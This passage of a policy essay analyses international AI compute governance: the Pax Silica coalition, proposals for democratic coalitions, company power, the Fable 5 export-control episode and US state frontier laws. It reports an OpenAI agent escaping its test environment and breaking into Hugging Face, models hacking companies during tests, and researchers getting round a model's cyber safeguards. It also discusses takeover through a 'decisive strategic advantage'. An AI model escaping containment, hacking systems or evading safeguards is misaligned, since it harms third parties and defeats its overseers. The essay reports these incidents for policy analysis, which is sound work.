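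The UAE has no comparable chokepoint, but it has money, energy and an unusual ability to build quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre there takes about 22 months from approval to operation, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. They ranked the UAE first of ten countries for the financial return on a new data centre. It lacks chips, but has obtained better terms for them through its own agreement with Washington. In return, the United States gets investment and a place to build quickly.

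War has made this bargain less equal. During the fighting with Iran in 2026, the Iranian military threatened OpenAI's Stargate data centre in the UAE, and by one estimate the price of insurance against war damage rose nineteen-fold. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a six-month delay with moderately higher costs would put returns in the UAE 1.7 percent below the American level. With a year's delay and larger cost increases, the UAE would drop to sixth place for returns. Its advantage depends on peace in the Gulf, and so to some extent on American protection.

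Not every government with strong leverage has held back. Japan is also a major supplier of chipmaking equipment, and it signed both declarations at the first opportunity. Its fear of China is a more likely explanation than its market share, much as fear of the Soviet Union shaped CoCom's lists.

Pax Silica is therefore an incremental arrangement under American leadership, and its members negotiated at least some of the wording. The United States chose the subject and the partners, but it did not have to coerce anyone because it asked for little. Fearon's theory predicts quick agreement on shallow commitments, and the coalition produced three declarations in eleven months. The draft letter was the clearest attempt to impose a condition on members. For now, the coalition's texts are voluntary and the compulsory rules are American regulations. If BIS made access to chips depend on obeying Pax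 Silica's rules, the coalition would become an imposed regime of the kind Gruber describes.

### Carnegie's coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue for a more selective group, in which democracies together dominate every stage of AI production. They think the countries that host the data centres will influence who controls AI and how people use it. They also expect authoritarian governments to hide failures, which would make accidents more likely if those governments led the race. In their view, no democracy can do this alone, since even the United States needs its partners' land, power, capital and factories.

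Their main evidence is a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre. In the United States, such a centre is worth roughly $10 billion over its lifetime. Each year of delay costs about $550 million, more than the $441 million cost of doubling the price of electricity. Delay costs more because a finished centre earns nearly $200 million a month at first, while land and labour are cheap compared with the chips, which cost about the same everywhere. They stress that much of the real data is confidential and that the trends in the model are more reliable than any single figure.

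The proposed coalition would approve its members' investments faster and develop supplies that democracies do not now control, such as critical minerals. It would also do joint research on safety and security and share standards for transparency and incident reporting. The joint research and shared standards bring it closer to a compute regime than Pax Silica has come. The proposal is meant to shift the balance towards democracies without speeding up the worldwide construction of data centres. That will be hard, since most of its advice is about building faster.

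The model also shows a limit to what a coalition can offer. Germany needs about eighteen months longer than the United States to finish a data centre. At the American rate, that delay costs a company about $800 million per data centre, and most of the remedy depends on German permits and power lines. Washington can promise chips, but it cannot connect a German data centre to the grid. A partner may therefore be able to get the greatest benefit of joining through its own reforms, without the coalition.

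Pax Silica has welcomed the UAE, which came first in the paper's own ranking, along with Qatar and Kazakhstan. None of the three is a democracy. Turning them away would lose the coalition money, minerals and sites where data centres can be built quickly, and might drive them towards China. Admitting them makes it harder to claim that the coalition keeps AI under democratic control, although it could still insist on secure data centres and honest reporting.

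### Washington's reliability and the hardening of blocs

Any coalition of this kind depends on the United States keeping its commitments, and its record since 2025 is poor. BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, cancelled the South Korean chipmakers' standing permission and suspended its rule on affiliates. South Korea and Singapore were founders of Pax Silica, but membership gave neither a committee where it could object to American decisions. An ally deciding whether to make a ten-year investment based on an American promise has good reason to ask whether the administration in office three years from now will keep it.

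Eighteen more signatories joined the coalition between December 2025 and August 2026, when the reversals were already public. Their joining is only weak evidence of trust in the coalition, because signing a non-binding declaration is an easy way to stay on good terms with the main supplier of AI chips. A request from Washington to give up sales or accept inspections will be a better test of that trust. Washington would have a stronger case for such a request if it had first accepted some limits on itself, as Ikenberry recommends, for example by promising to consult members before changing the chip rules that affect them.

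The coalition may also deepen the division it was created to manage. In August, maps of a "new Cold War" began to circulate online, with signatories of Pax Silica in blue and those of WAICO in red, according to Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026). Only Kazakhstan belonged to both groups. If Washington enforced the choice set out in its draft letter, governments between the two groups would have more reason to buy Chinese chips as they became available. Huawei would then get the guaranteed foreign market that opponents of the Diffusion Rule warned about.

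How much this matters depends on the coalition's purpose. CoCom excluded its adversary and still worked for decades, because its members only wanted to keep technology away from the Soviet Union. Suppliers can deny chips to China in the same way, at least while China cannot make enough of its own. But they cannot stop a Chinese company from training a dangerous model on chips it already has, and Washington would need Beijing's consent to prevent that. The American government seems to accept this, since it has been holding direct talks with Beijing on AI safety while building a coalition that excludes China.

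## Whether a leading company could impose the rules

A company, as well as a government, might found a compute regime. American companies design most of the chips, own most of the data centres and decide who may use the best models, and they can change their terms without a legislature's approval. They also spend far more on AI than the American government does. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the government's investment in non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

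AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic control access to models, while chip designers such as Nvidia and cloud providers such as Amazon control access to compute. Google develops models, designs chips and provides cloud services. A customer that one developer turns away can usually go to another, but a developer that loses its chips or its place in a data centre will find them much harder to replace, because supply is short.

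### How a company might come to dictate terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most ambitious case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. He argued that a first mover could gain one if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, because rivals would be too far behind to catch up in time. If the change took years, several projects would probably go through it together. A company with such an advantage would not need a chokepoint in the chip supply. Segal suggests that it could seize power through cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons.

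How long a lead a company would need to impose the rules depends on how fast AI improves. If capability doubles once a year, a company seven weeks ahead of its nearest rival has a system about 10 percent more capable than the rival's. If AI systems take over AI research and capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes its system about eleven times as capable.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a milder argument of this kind about countries. Anthropic expects a lead in chips to reinforce itself, and thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese developers. The company would profit from the policies it recommends. It also says the competition has no finish line, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a decisive advantage. The plan depends on the US government tightening its export controls, so even a developer that hopes for a durable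 lead relies on the state to secure it.

Other writers think companies are powerful enough already. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI power paradox*, claim that technology companies exercise a kind of sovereignty over the digital spaces they created. Outside China, they write, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do, who can use them and where. They conclude that companies should sign international agreements on AI, though without the same rights as states. Suleyman was running an AI developer at the time and had an interest in that conclusion. Segal thinks companies could also use their power beyond their own products, by setting safety standards that pre-empt government rules or by cutting off a weaker state during a tax dispute.

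Companies already use several of the tools they would need to impose rules. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported in early June that the partners included banks and big technology companies, and that Anthropic had just added another 150 organisations. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Organisations without access had to wait for others, possibly attackers, to find their flaws, so a company that controls such a model could ask a lot in return for access.

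Developers also restrict whole regions. OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities in countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. A few weeks later BIS adopted a similar ownership test for its blacklist.

Chip designers could check where their products are. In late 2025 Nvidia developed software that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A smuggler could delay the reply but could not make the signal travel faster. But Nvidia made the software optional, and it has publicly rejected building "kill switches" into its chips,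 so the check could reveal a smuggled chip but not disable it.

### Seven weeks at the top

There is little evidence that one developer could dictate terms for long. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay was about seven weeks. From the first day, a country that disliked the leader's conditions could use a rival's model of nearly the same quality, wait for a new leader, or download an open model a few months behind.

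Rankings can miss part of a developer's lead, because it may keep its best model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Past turnover also cannot rule out Bostrom's scenario, which involves much faster progress. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He has reason to stress the speed of progress. But if he is right, the leader has kept changing frequently even as models automated part of the work, so a lasting lead would take more than partial automation.

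Nvidia's position is stronger. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Nvidia could in principle refuse to supply any data centre that rejected inspections, and Huawei could not replace the missing chips. But Google and Amazon could replace some of them with their own. Nvidia also cannot make its products without TSMC or export them to many countries without permission from BIS.

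A leading company also has less reason to impose rules than a government does. Every customer it refuses costs it revenue and strengthens a competitor, while everyone shares the benefits of a safer world. The dominant state in Kindleberger's theory gained enough from stability to pay for it alone, but a chip designer would have to convince its shareholders that it would gain enough to do the same.

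### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that tries to make rules for the world must first get its own government to tolerate them. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for classified military work on the condition that the armed forces not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon objected. According to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a developer can argue that its model should keep to the values it was built with, while a military customer can reply that no supplier should have a veto over lawful operations.

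Segal reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. He thinks the Pentagon wanted to punish the company and intimidate others. Yet at the time Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran, and by early June there were reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Because parts of the government wanted its products, Anthropic had some bargaining power, though much less than it would have needed to impose its conditions.

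### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

The government showed its power over a developer more directly in June 2026. Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and Claude Mythos 5, for trusted partners, had fewer.

Three days later, Anthropic received an order that barred all foreign nationals from both versions, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that everyone lost access because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

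The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which Fortune (2026) describes as one of Anthropic's top investors. The researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic answered that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept very little from a foreign attacker. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and The Cairo Review notes that many details remain classified or disputed.

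The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to give officials earlier access to important new models, tell them quickly about serious ways round its safeguards, provide staff and compute for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often.

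Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, a large part of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays on top. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the use of export controls against a model's foreign users as an escalation. Such controls could suddenly cut off a foreign government that had accepted a developer's rules in return for access, even if it had kept every rule and the developer wanted to keep serving it.

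Amazon's part in the episode suggests that a cloud provider may have more influence than a developer. The Cairo Review expects cloud providers to become "quasi-regulators", since developers depend on them for training, deployment and security monitoring. According to public reporting it cites, Amazon's cloud division took its concerns to senior officials. But the government, not Amazon, stopped the model, so the episode is better evidence that Amazon has access to Washington than that it can set rules by itself.

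The Cairo Review also points out that a developer hoping to govern through restricted release concedes the main premise of the argument for state control when it declares a model too dangerous for the public. A model powerful enough to give a company leverage over other countries would also give the company's own government the strongest reason to take charge. To reach Bostrom's decisive advantage, a company would have to act before officials understood what it had, or have their support.

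Chinese companies have even less room to act alone, because Beijing can steer them through model registration, state purchasing and the allocation of compute.

Even without imposing rules, the companies can still influence what governments adopt. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of "jailbreaks", or ways around a model's safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Officials had no agreed scale of this kind in June. If they adopt this one, the companies will have written part of the rules.

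### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that the industry act together. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and cooperation among countries. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Together with Amodei, they were roughly the kind of small group that Snidal thought could replace a hegemon.

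Their statements bound them to very little, however. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others and that OpenAI promised to match it. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI only posted that Amodei was right. Coordination on pace remained a proposal, with no agreed speed or limit on training and no penalty for a company that carried on as before.

Even so, subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued them within a week. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the four plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, but object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, which they say makes paid subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs trace the alleged agreement to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not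 to unilaterally slow" development. The employees wanted the government to support a worldwide slowdown, but the plaintiffs treat the statement as an early sign of collusion.

The vagueness of the pledges may help the companies in court, because it is hard to prove an agreement that required so little. A serious pact would be more useful for safety but easier to attack as a cartel. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work could start without one.

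President Trump was unsympathetic at first, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Chinese state media objected because Amodei had also written that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. China Daily compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Chinese developers had little reason to accept a slowdown meant partly to keep them behind.

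### The White House accord

On 29 September the president nonetheless signed a one-page accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, keep an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of its board oversee both. The accord is voluntary, and it says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

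The companies met officials again on 3 December and set some dates, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
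| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 (an aim) |

After two months, the main results were a timetable and a promise to write standards. The auditors resemble the outside evaluators in Amodei's first proposal, but none of the four layers deals with his second proposal, which concerns the pace of development. A company could meet every deadline and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. An auditor who found a serious fault could report it to the board, but the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop the work.

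The accord is also missing Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out a large share of the world's compute, and all Chinese companies. Nvidia did sign, but the four layers cover models and do not require it to refuse chips to anyone. If Nvidia and the cloud providers supplied only developers that had passed an audit, the accord would have real force, even over developers that never signed it. But an agreement to refuse customers would raise its own antitrust problems, and companies would be very unlikely to risk it without a law or a government waiver.

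### Private speed and public consent

The people who live under a company's rules did not elect it and cannot vote it out. Bremmer and Suleyman want companies at the negotiating table, but accept that companies lack the legitimacy that states get from democracy or a social contract. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in the antitrust case, objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" among very powerful companies. He represents one side in a lawsuit, but a developer that helps write safety rules can choose ones that it already meets and a smaller rival cannot afford to meet. Countries that think a safety rule exists to protect a company's market will also have more reason to look for another supplier, which could shorten the life of the rules.

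The usual reply is that legislatures are too slow. European regulation of earlier digital technologies took a decade or more, by Bremmer and Suleyman's count, and the United States still has not finished its own. Ball (2025) adds in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers now adjust their models almost weekly. Many legal thresholds also did not cover the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to additional training after the main run. A company can change its rules as quickly as its products. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5's filter in less than three weeks.

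That reply is right about legislation but not about all government action. The fastest decision in the Fable 5 affair was the government's order, which took effect the evening it arrived. It was also blunt, and officials withdrew it after 18 days. Both sides could therefore act quickly, but neither had a settled procedure for weighing evidence or hearing objections from the foreign users who lost access.

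Ball proposes a compromise in which the government would license several private bodies to certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The bodies could revise their standards quickly and compete to find better methods, with safeguards against competing by lowering standards. They could also pass safety information between developers, which Ball thinks would carry less antitrust risk than companies sharing it directly.

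The scheme would give private rules some public authority, but a government would have to set it up. Its reach would also be mostly national, because protection from American lawsuits is worth little to a developer with no customers or assets in the United States.

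## Rules that build up through national laws, summits and institutes

Governments have been regulating frontier AI piece by piece. Since 2023, the European Union and three American states have passed laws covering models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Diplomats have met at a series of AI summits, and several countries have opened public institutes to test models. Together, these laws, summits and institutes are the closest existing thing to an incremental compute regime, and they have already remained in place after the United States, which holds most of the compute, changed its position.

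### How one threshold spread from law to law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It also required owners of large computing clusters to report their location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips.

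President Trump withdrew the order on 20 January 2025, ending its duties. California legislators had already used its figure of 10^26 in Senate Bill 1047, together with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024 but a year later signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, with the same figure. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Both also use 10^26, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

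The European Union chose a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), the EU presumes that a model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer may contest the presumption.

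| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties | In force | Covers a run of 3 × 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Report training runs, test results and large clusters | Withdrawn January 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Yes |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | No |
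| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | No |
| Illinois act | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours, hire an outside auditor every year | January 2027, with most duties from January 2028 | No |

A developer could complete a run of 3 × 10^25 operations on 10,000 H100s in about three months, at 40 percent of full speed. If it offers the model in Europe, it must meet the EU's duties for systemic risk. In the United States, none of the three state laws covers the model, because its training used less than a third of their computation threshold. But this can change after the main run, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the total. Another 7 × 10^25 operations of such training would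 bring the model to the American threshold.

The state laws put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but their penalties are small for companies of that size. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026) and $3 million for a repeated violation in Illinois (National Law Review, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The EU can fine a developer 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

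Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement that California dropped. California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but a later Assembly analysis lists their removal among the concessions that got the bill passed. Illinois made audits compulsory from January 2028, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes it as the first state to do so.

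The duties closest to the hardware did not survive in the same way. No state took up Biden's requirement to report large clusters. SB 1047 would have put obligations on companies that rent out compute, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, but SB 53 applies only to developers. Under all the surviving laws, compute determines which models are regulated, but a government could not use any of these laws to find out where the chips are. To track chips, a regime would have to add its own rules, probably with the help of export controls.

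### What the summits and institutes added

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that twenty-eight countries agreed there to commission a scientific report on advanced AI. Britain and the United States also announced public institutes to test frontier models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco that November, without China.

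The Seoul promises were voluntary, but some of their content later became law. In SB 53, California's legislators noted that the main developers already published safety frameworks by choice, complained that the quality varied, and made publication compulsory. Supporters of the incremental route expect rules to develop this way, with promises that are easy to keep becoming normal practice, which legislatures can then require with little opposition.

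Governments became less enthusiastic after the Seoul summit. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement of the Paris "action" summit in February 2025, though China signed it. New Delhi hosted an "impact" summit a year later. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The American institute kept testing models under its new name. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were much easier to hijack than comparable ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute has little money, however. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a spending package that would allow it up to $10 million. At the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect, the largest American technology companies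 will spend $10 million on AI clusters about every eight minutes in 2026.

The federal government partly returned to oversight in June 2026. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* describes an executive order that set up voluntary vetting of advanced models, after about seventeen months without any such federal scheme. Unlike Biden's order, it contains no threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to cover. The state laws did not depend on either president, which is the strongest evidence here that rules made by many separate bodies can survive a change in federal policy.

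### The argument for several bodies

A 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper calls the likely outcome a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no one in charge of the whole. Climate policy works like this, with separate bodies for treaties, science and money. The paper gives three reasons to want the same for AI. Different tasks, such as explaining the science and regulating military use, need different institutions. Membership can vary, so China could join a body that assesses risks but not one that shares security secrets. Governments can also start with declarations and shared practices while they cannot yet agree on treaties.

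Huw Roberts and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024). They doubted that competing states would give a new central body real authority, or that such a body would escape the paralysis of existing ones. They preferred giving existing institutions more staff and expertise and coordinating their work.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of trade, environmental and other regimes and found arguments for and against centralisation. A central body has more political weight, and a small country can more easily afford to send delegates to one organisation than to ten. But such a body tends to be slow, may break down when conditions change, and has trouble combining strict rules with wide membership. They warned that a badly designed central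 body could be worse than none, since governments would find it hard to replace. They advised watching whether the scattered institutions were organising themselves or failing to cover the problem.

By that standard, the American states have done quite well. Their three laws share a threshold and a revenue test, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, credits that law with inspiring the other two. OpenAI wrote a single governance framework to fit all three. The laws apply to any developer whose models are available in those states, so a company cannot escape them by moving its headquarters to another state.

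Rules may converge simply because they require little that the leading companies were not already doing, which is Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's point about shallow agreements. The small fines fit this explanation. *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. But at least one duty is new, since companies do not now hire auditors who must send their findings to the state.

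### Gaps, lax forums and China

The Carnegie Endowment concedes that a regime complex can leave gaps and duplicate work, and that dissatisfied governments can turn to other bodies or set up rival ones. Rival bodies have already appeared. China founded WAICO while the United States was recruiting members for Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan joined both. Developers can avoid rules more simply, by choosing where to release a model. A developer whose model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can release it in the United States, where no frontier law would cover it, and keep it out of Europe until it decides whether a release there is worth complying with the EU's duties.

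Laws can also get weaker. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, faced lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department, and replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a civil liberties group's complaint that the new version removed important testing requirements.

The federal government could also override all three frontier laws at once. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but a presidential order that December set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would replace the state rules with federal ones but keep the 10^26 threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November 2026 Lori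 Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

The incremental route is also slow. Biden issued his order in October 2023, and the first compulsory audits of frontier developers in the United States will start more than four years later. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who objects to a proposed three-year ban on new state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The same objection applies to state legislation, since Fiefia withdrew his own bill in Utah earlier in 2026 and has to start again.

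None of these measures gives anyone much control over AI development in China. Chinese developers must obey the EU's rules if they sell in Europe, and the state laws apply on paper to any model that Californians can use. But the Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. The laws also provide no way to inspect a data centre in China. China has binding AI rules of its own, some in force since 2023, but according to an earlier Carnegie paper, their main purpose is to control information.

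### Compute that the thresholds miss

A fixed compute threshold tracks the frontier less well over time, for two reasons. As developers train larger models, more models exceed the threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Mondaq cites a forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Better algorithms also let developers build more capable models without crossing the threshold. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take 3 × 10^25 in about fourteen months.

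Developers now also spend more of their compute after the main training run, and the laws count some of it. California's law counts compute used for reinforcement learning. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces a recital of the EU's act that counts compute used for anything meant to improve a model before its release, including generating synthetic training data. Under the EU's guidelines, the total for a small model derived from a large one also includes the large model's total.

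But neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer a question. If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and later, without further training, lets it reason a hundred times longer on each hard problem, the model may find software flaws it could not find before. Its training total, and so its position relative to the thresholds, stays the same.

The EU is better placed to fix this. Its act requires the European Commission to update the threshold when necessary, and lets it designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. An earlier version of California's law had the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed this and instead asked the state's technology department for yearly advice, starting in 2027, so every change will need a new law. LawAI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* argues more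 generally that many approaches to governing AI will be too static unless they adapt to changes in technology and politics.

### Whether a crisis has to open the way

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that better summits will produce binding international rules. The United States hosts the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it sees little reason to accept limits from abroad. China will not let outsiders examine its models' weights and training. Smaller countries worry about losing access to the technology and are less keen on strict rules.

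In their view, only a disaster may change this. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and makes it harder for any one government to block them. They cite the Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to international safety norms, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to the Financial Stability Board and new rules for banks. They advise preparing for such a crisis by drafting treaties that governments could adopt quickly, agreeing in advance on unacceptable risks, and giving the safety institutes the money and authority to respond.

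Chernobyl supports the part of the argument about preparation. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, on early warning and on assistance. They could act this quickly largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed. If AI follows the same pattern, a crisis would build on the incremental route, because governments that wanted stronger rules could use institutes and reporting rules that had looked weak in ordinary times.

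The argument is hard to test. Wilkinson and colleagues mostly chose cases in which a crisis led to rules, though they include the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. If a serious incident produces no rules, the argument's defenders can always say it was not serious enough. A crisis also determines which problem governments address. After a financial crash caused by AI, they might regulate trading systems but not training runs.

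### The incidents of summer 2026

Their March 2026 paper faced a modest test within months. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its closed test environment and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests mistakenly connected to the internet. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces the reaction in Washington.

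Bills followed within days. Senator Mark Warner proposed testing models before release. Two members of the House introduced an "AI Kill Switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

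None of these had become law by early December. In mid-September, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no bill from the House's main AI package had reached a full House vote, and on 2 December Keith still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The White House accord of September is voluntary. BIS's November rule on rented chips is binding, but it dealt with Chinese customers. The Illinois legislature passed the state's law in May, and the governor signed it on 6 July, before the Hugging Face break-in became public. The EU's and California's rules are older. It is hard to find a binding rule anywhere that a government adopted because of the incidents.

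Even the rules already in force may not have covered them. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most of its definition depends on injury, death or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently caused none of these. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI could argue that its agent's escape did not meet that test. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents.

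Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and let federal officials order developers to correct weak safeguards. The November 2026 elections improved its chances. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill through the House but not to override a veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

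## Draft treaties on AI compute and the talks between Washington and Beijing

No law, coalition or pledge yet lets the United States or China check what the other's data centres are training. Several researchers have designed agreements that would allow such checks. They disagree mainly about who should found the regime. The choice matters because the United States and its allies can withhold chips from China but cannot inspect its data centres without its consent.

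### From a joint ban to a chip club

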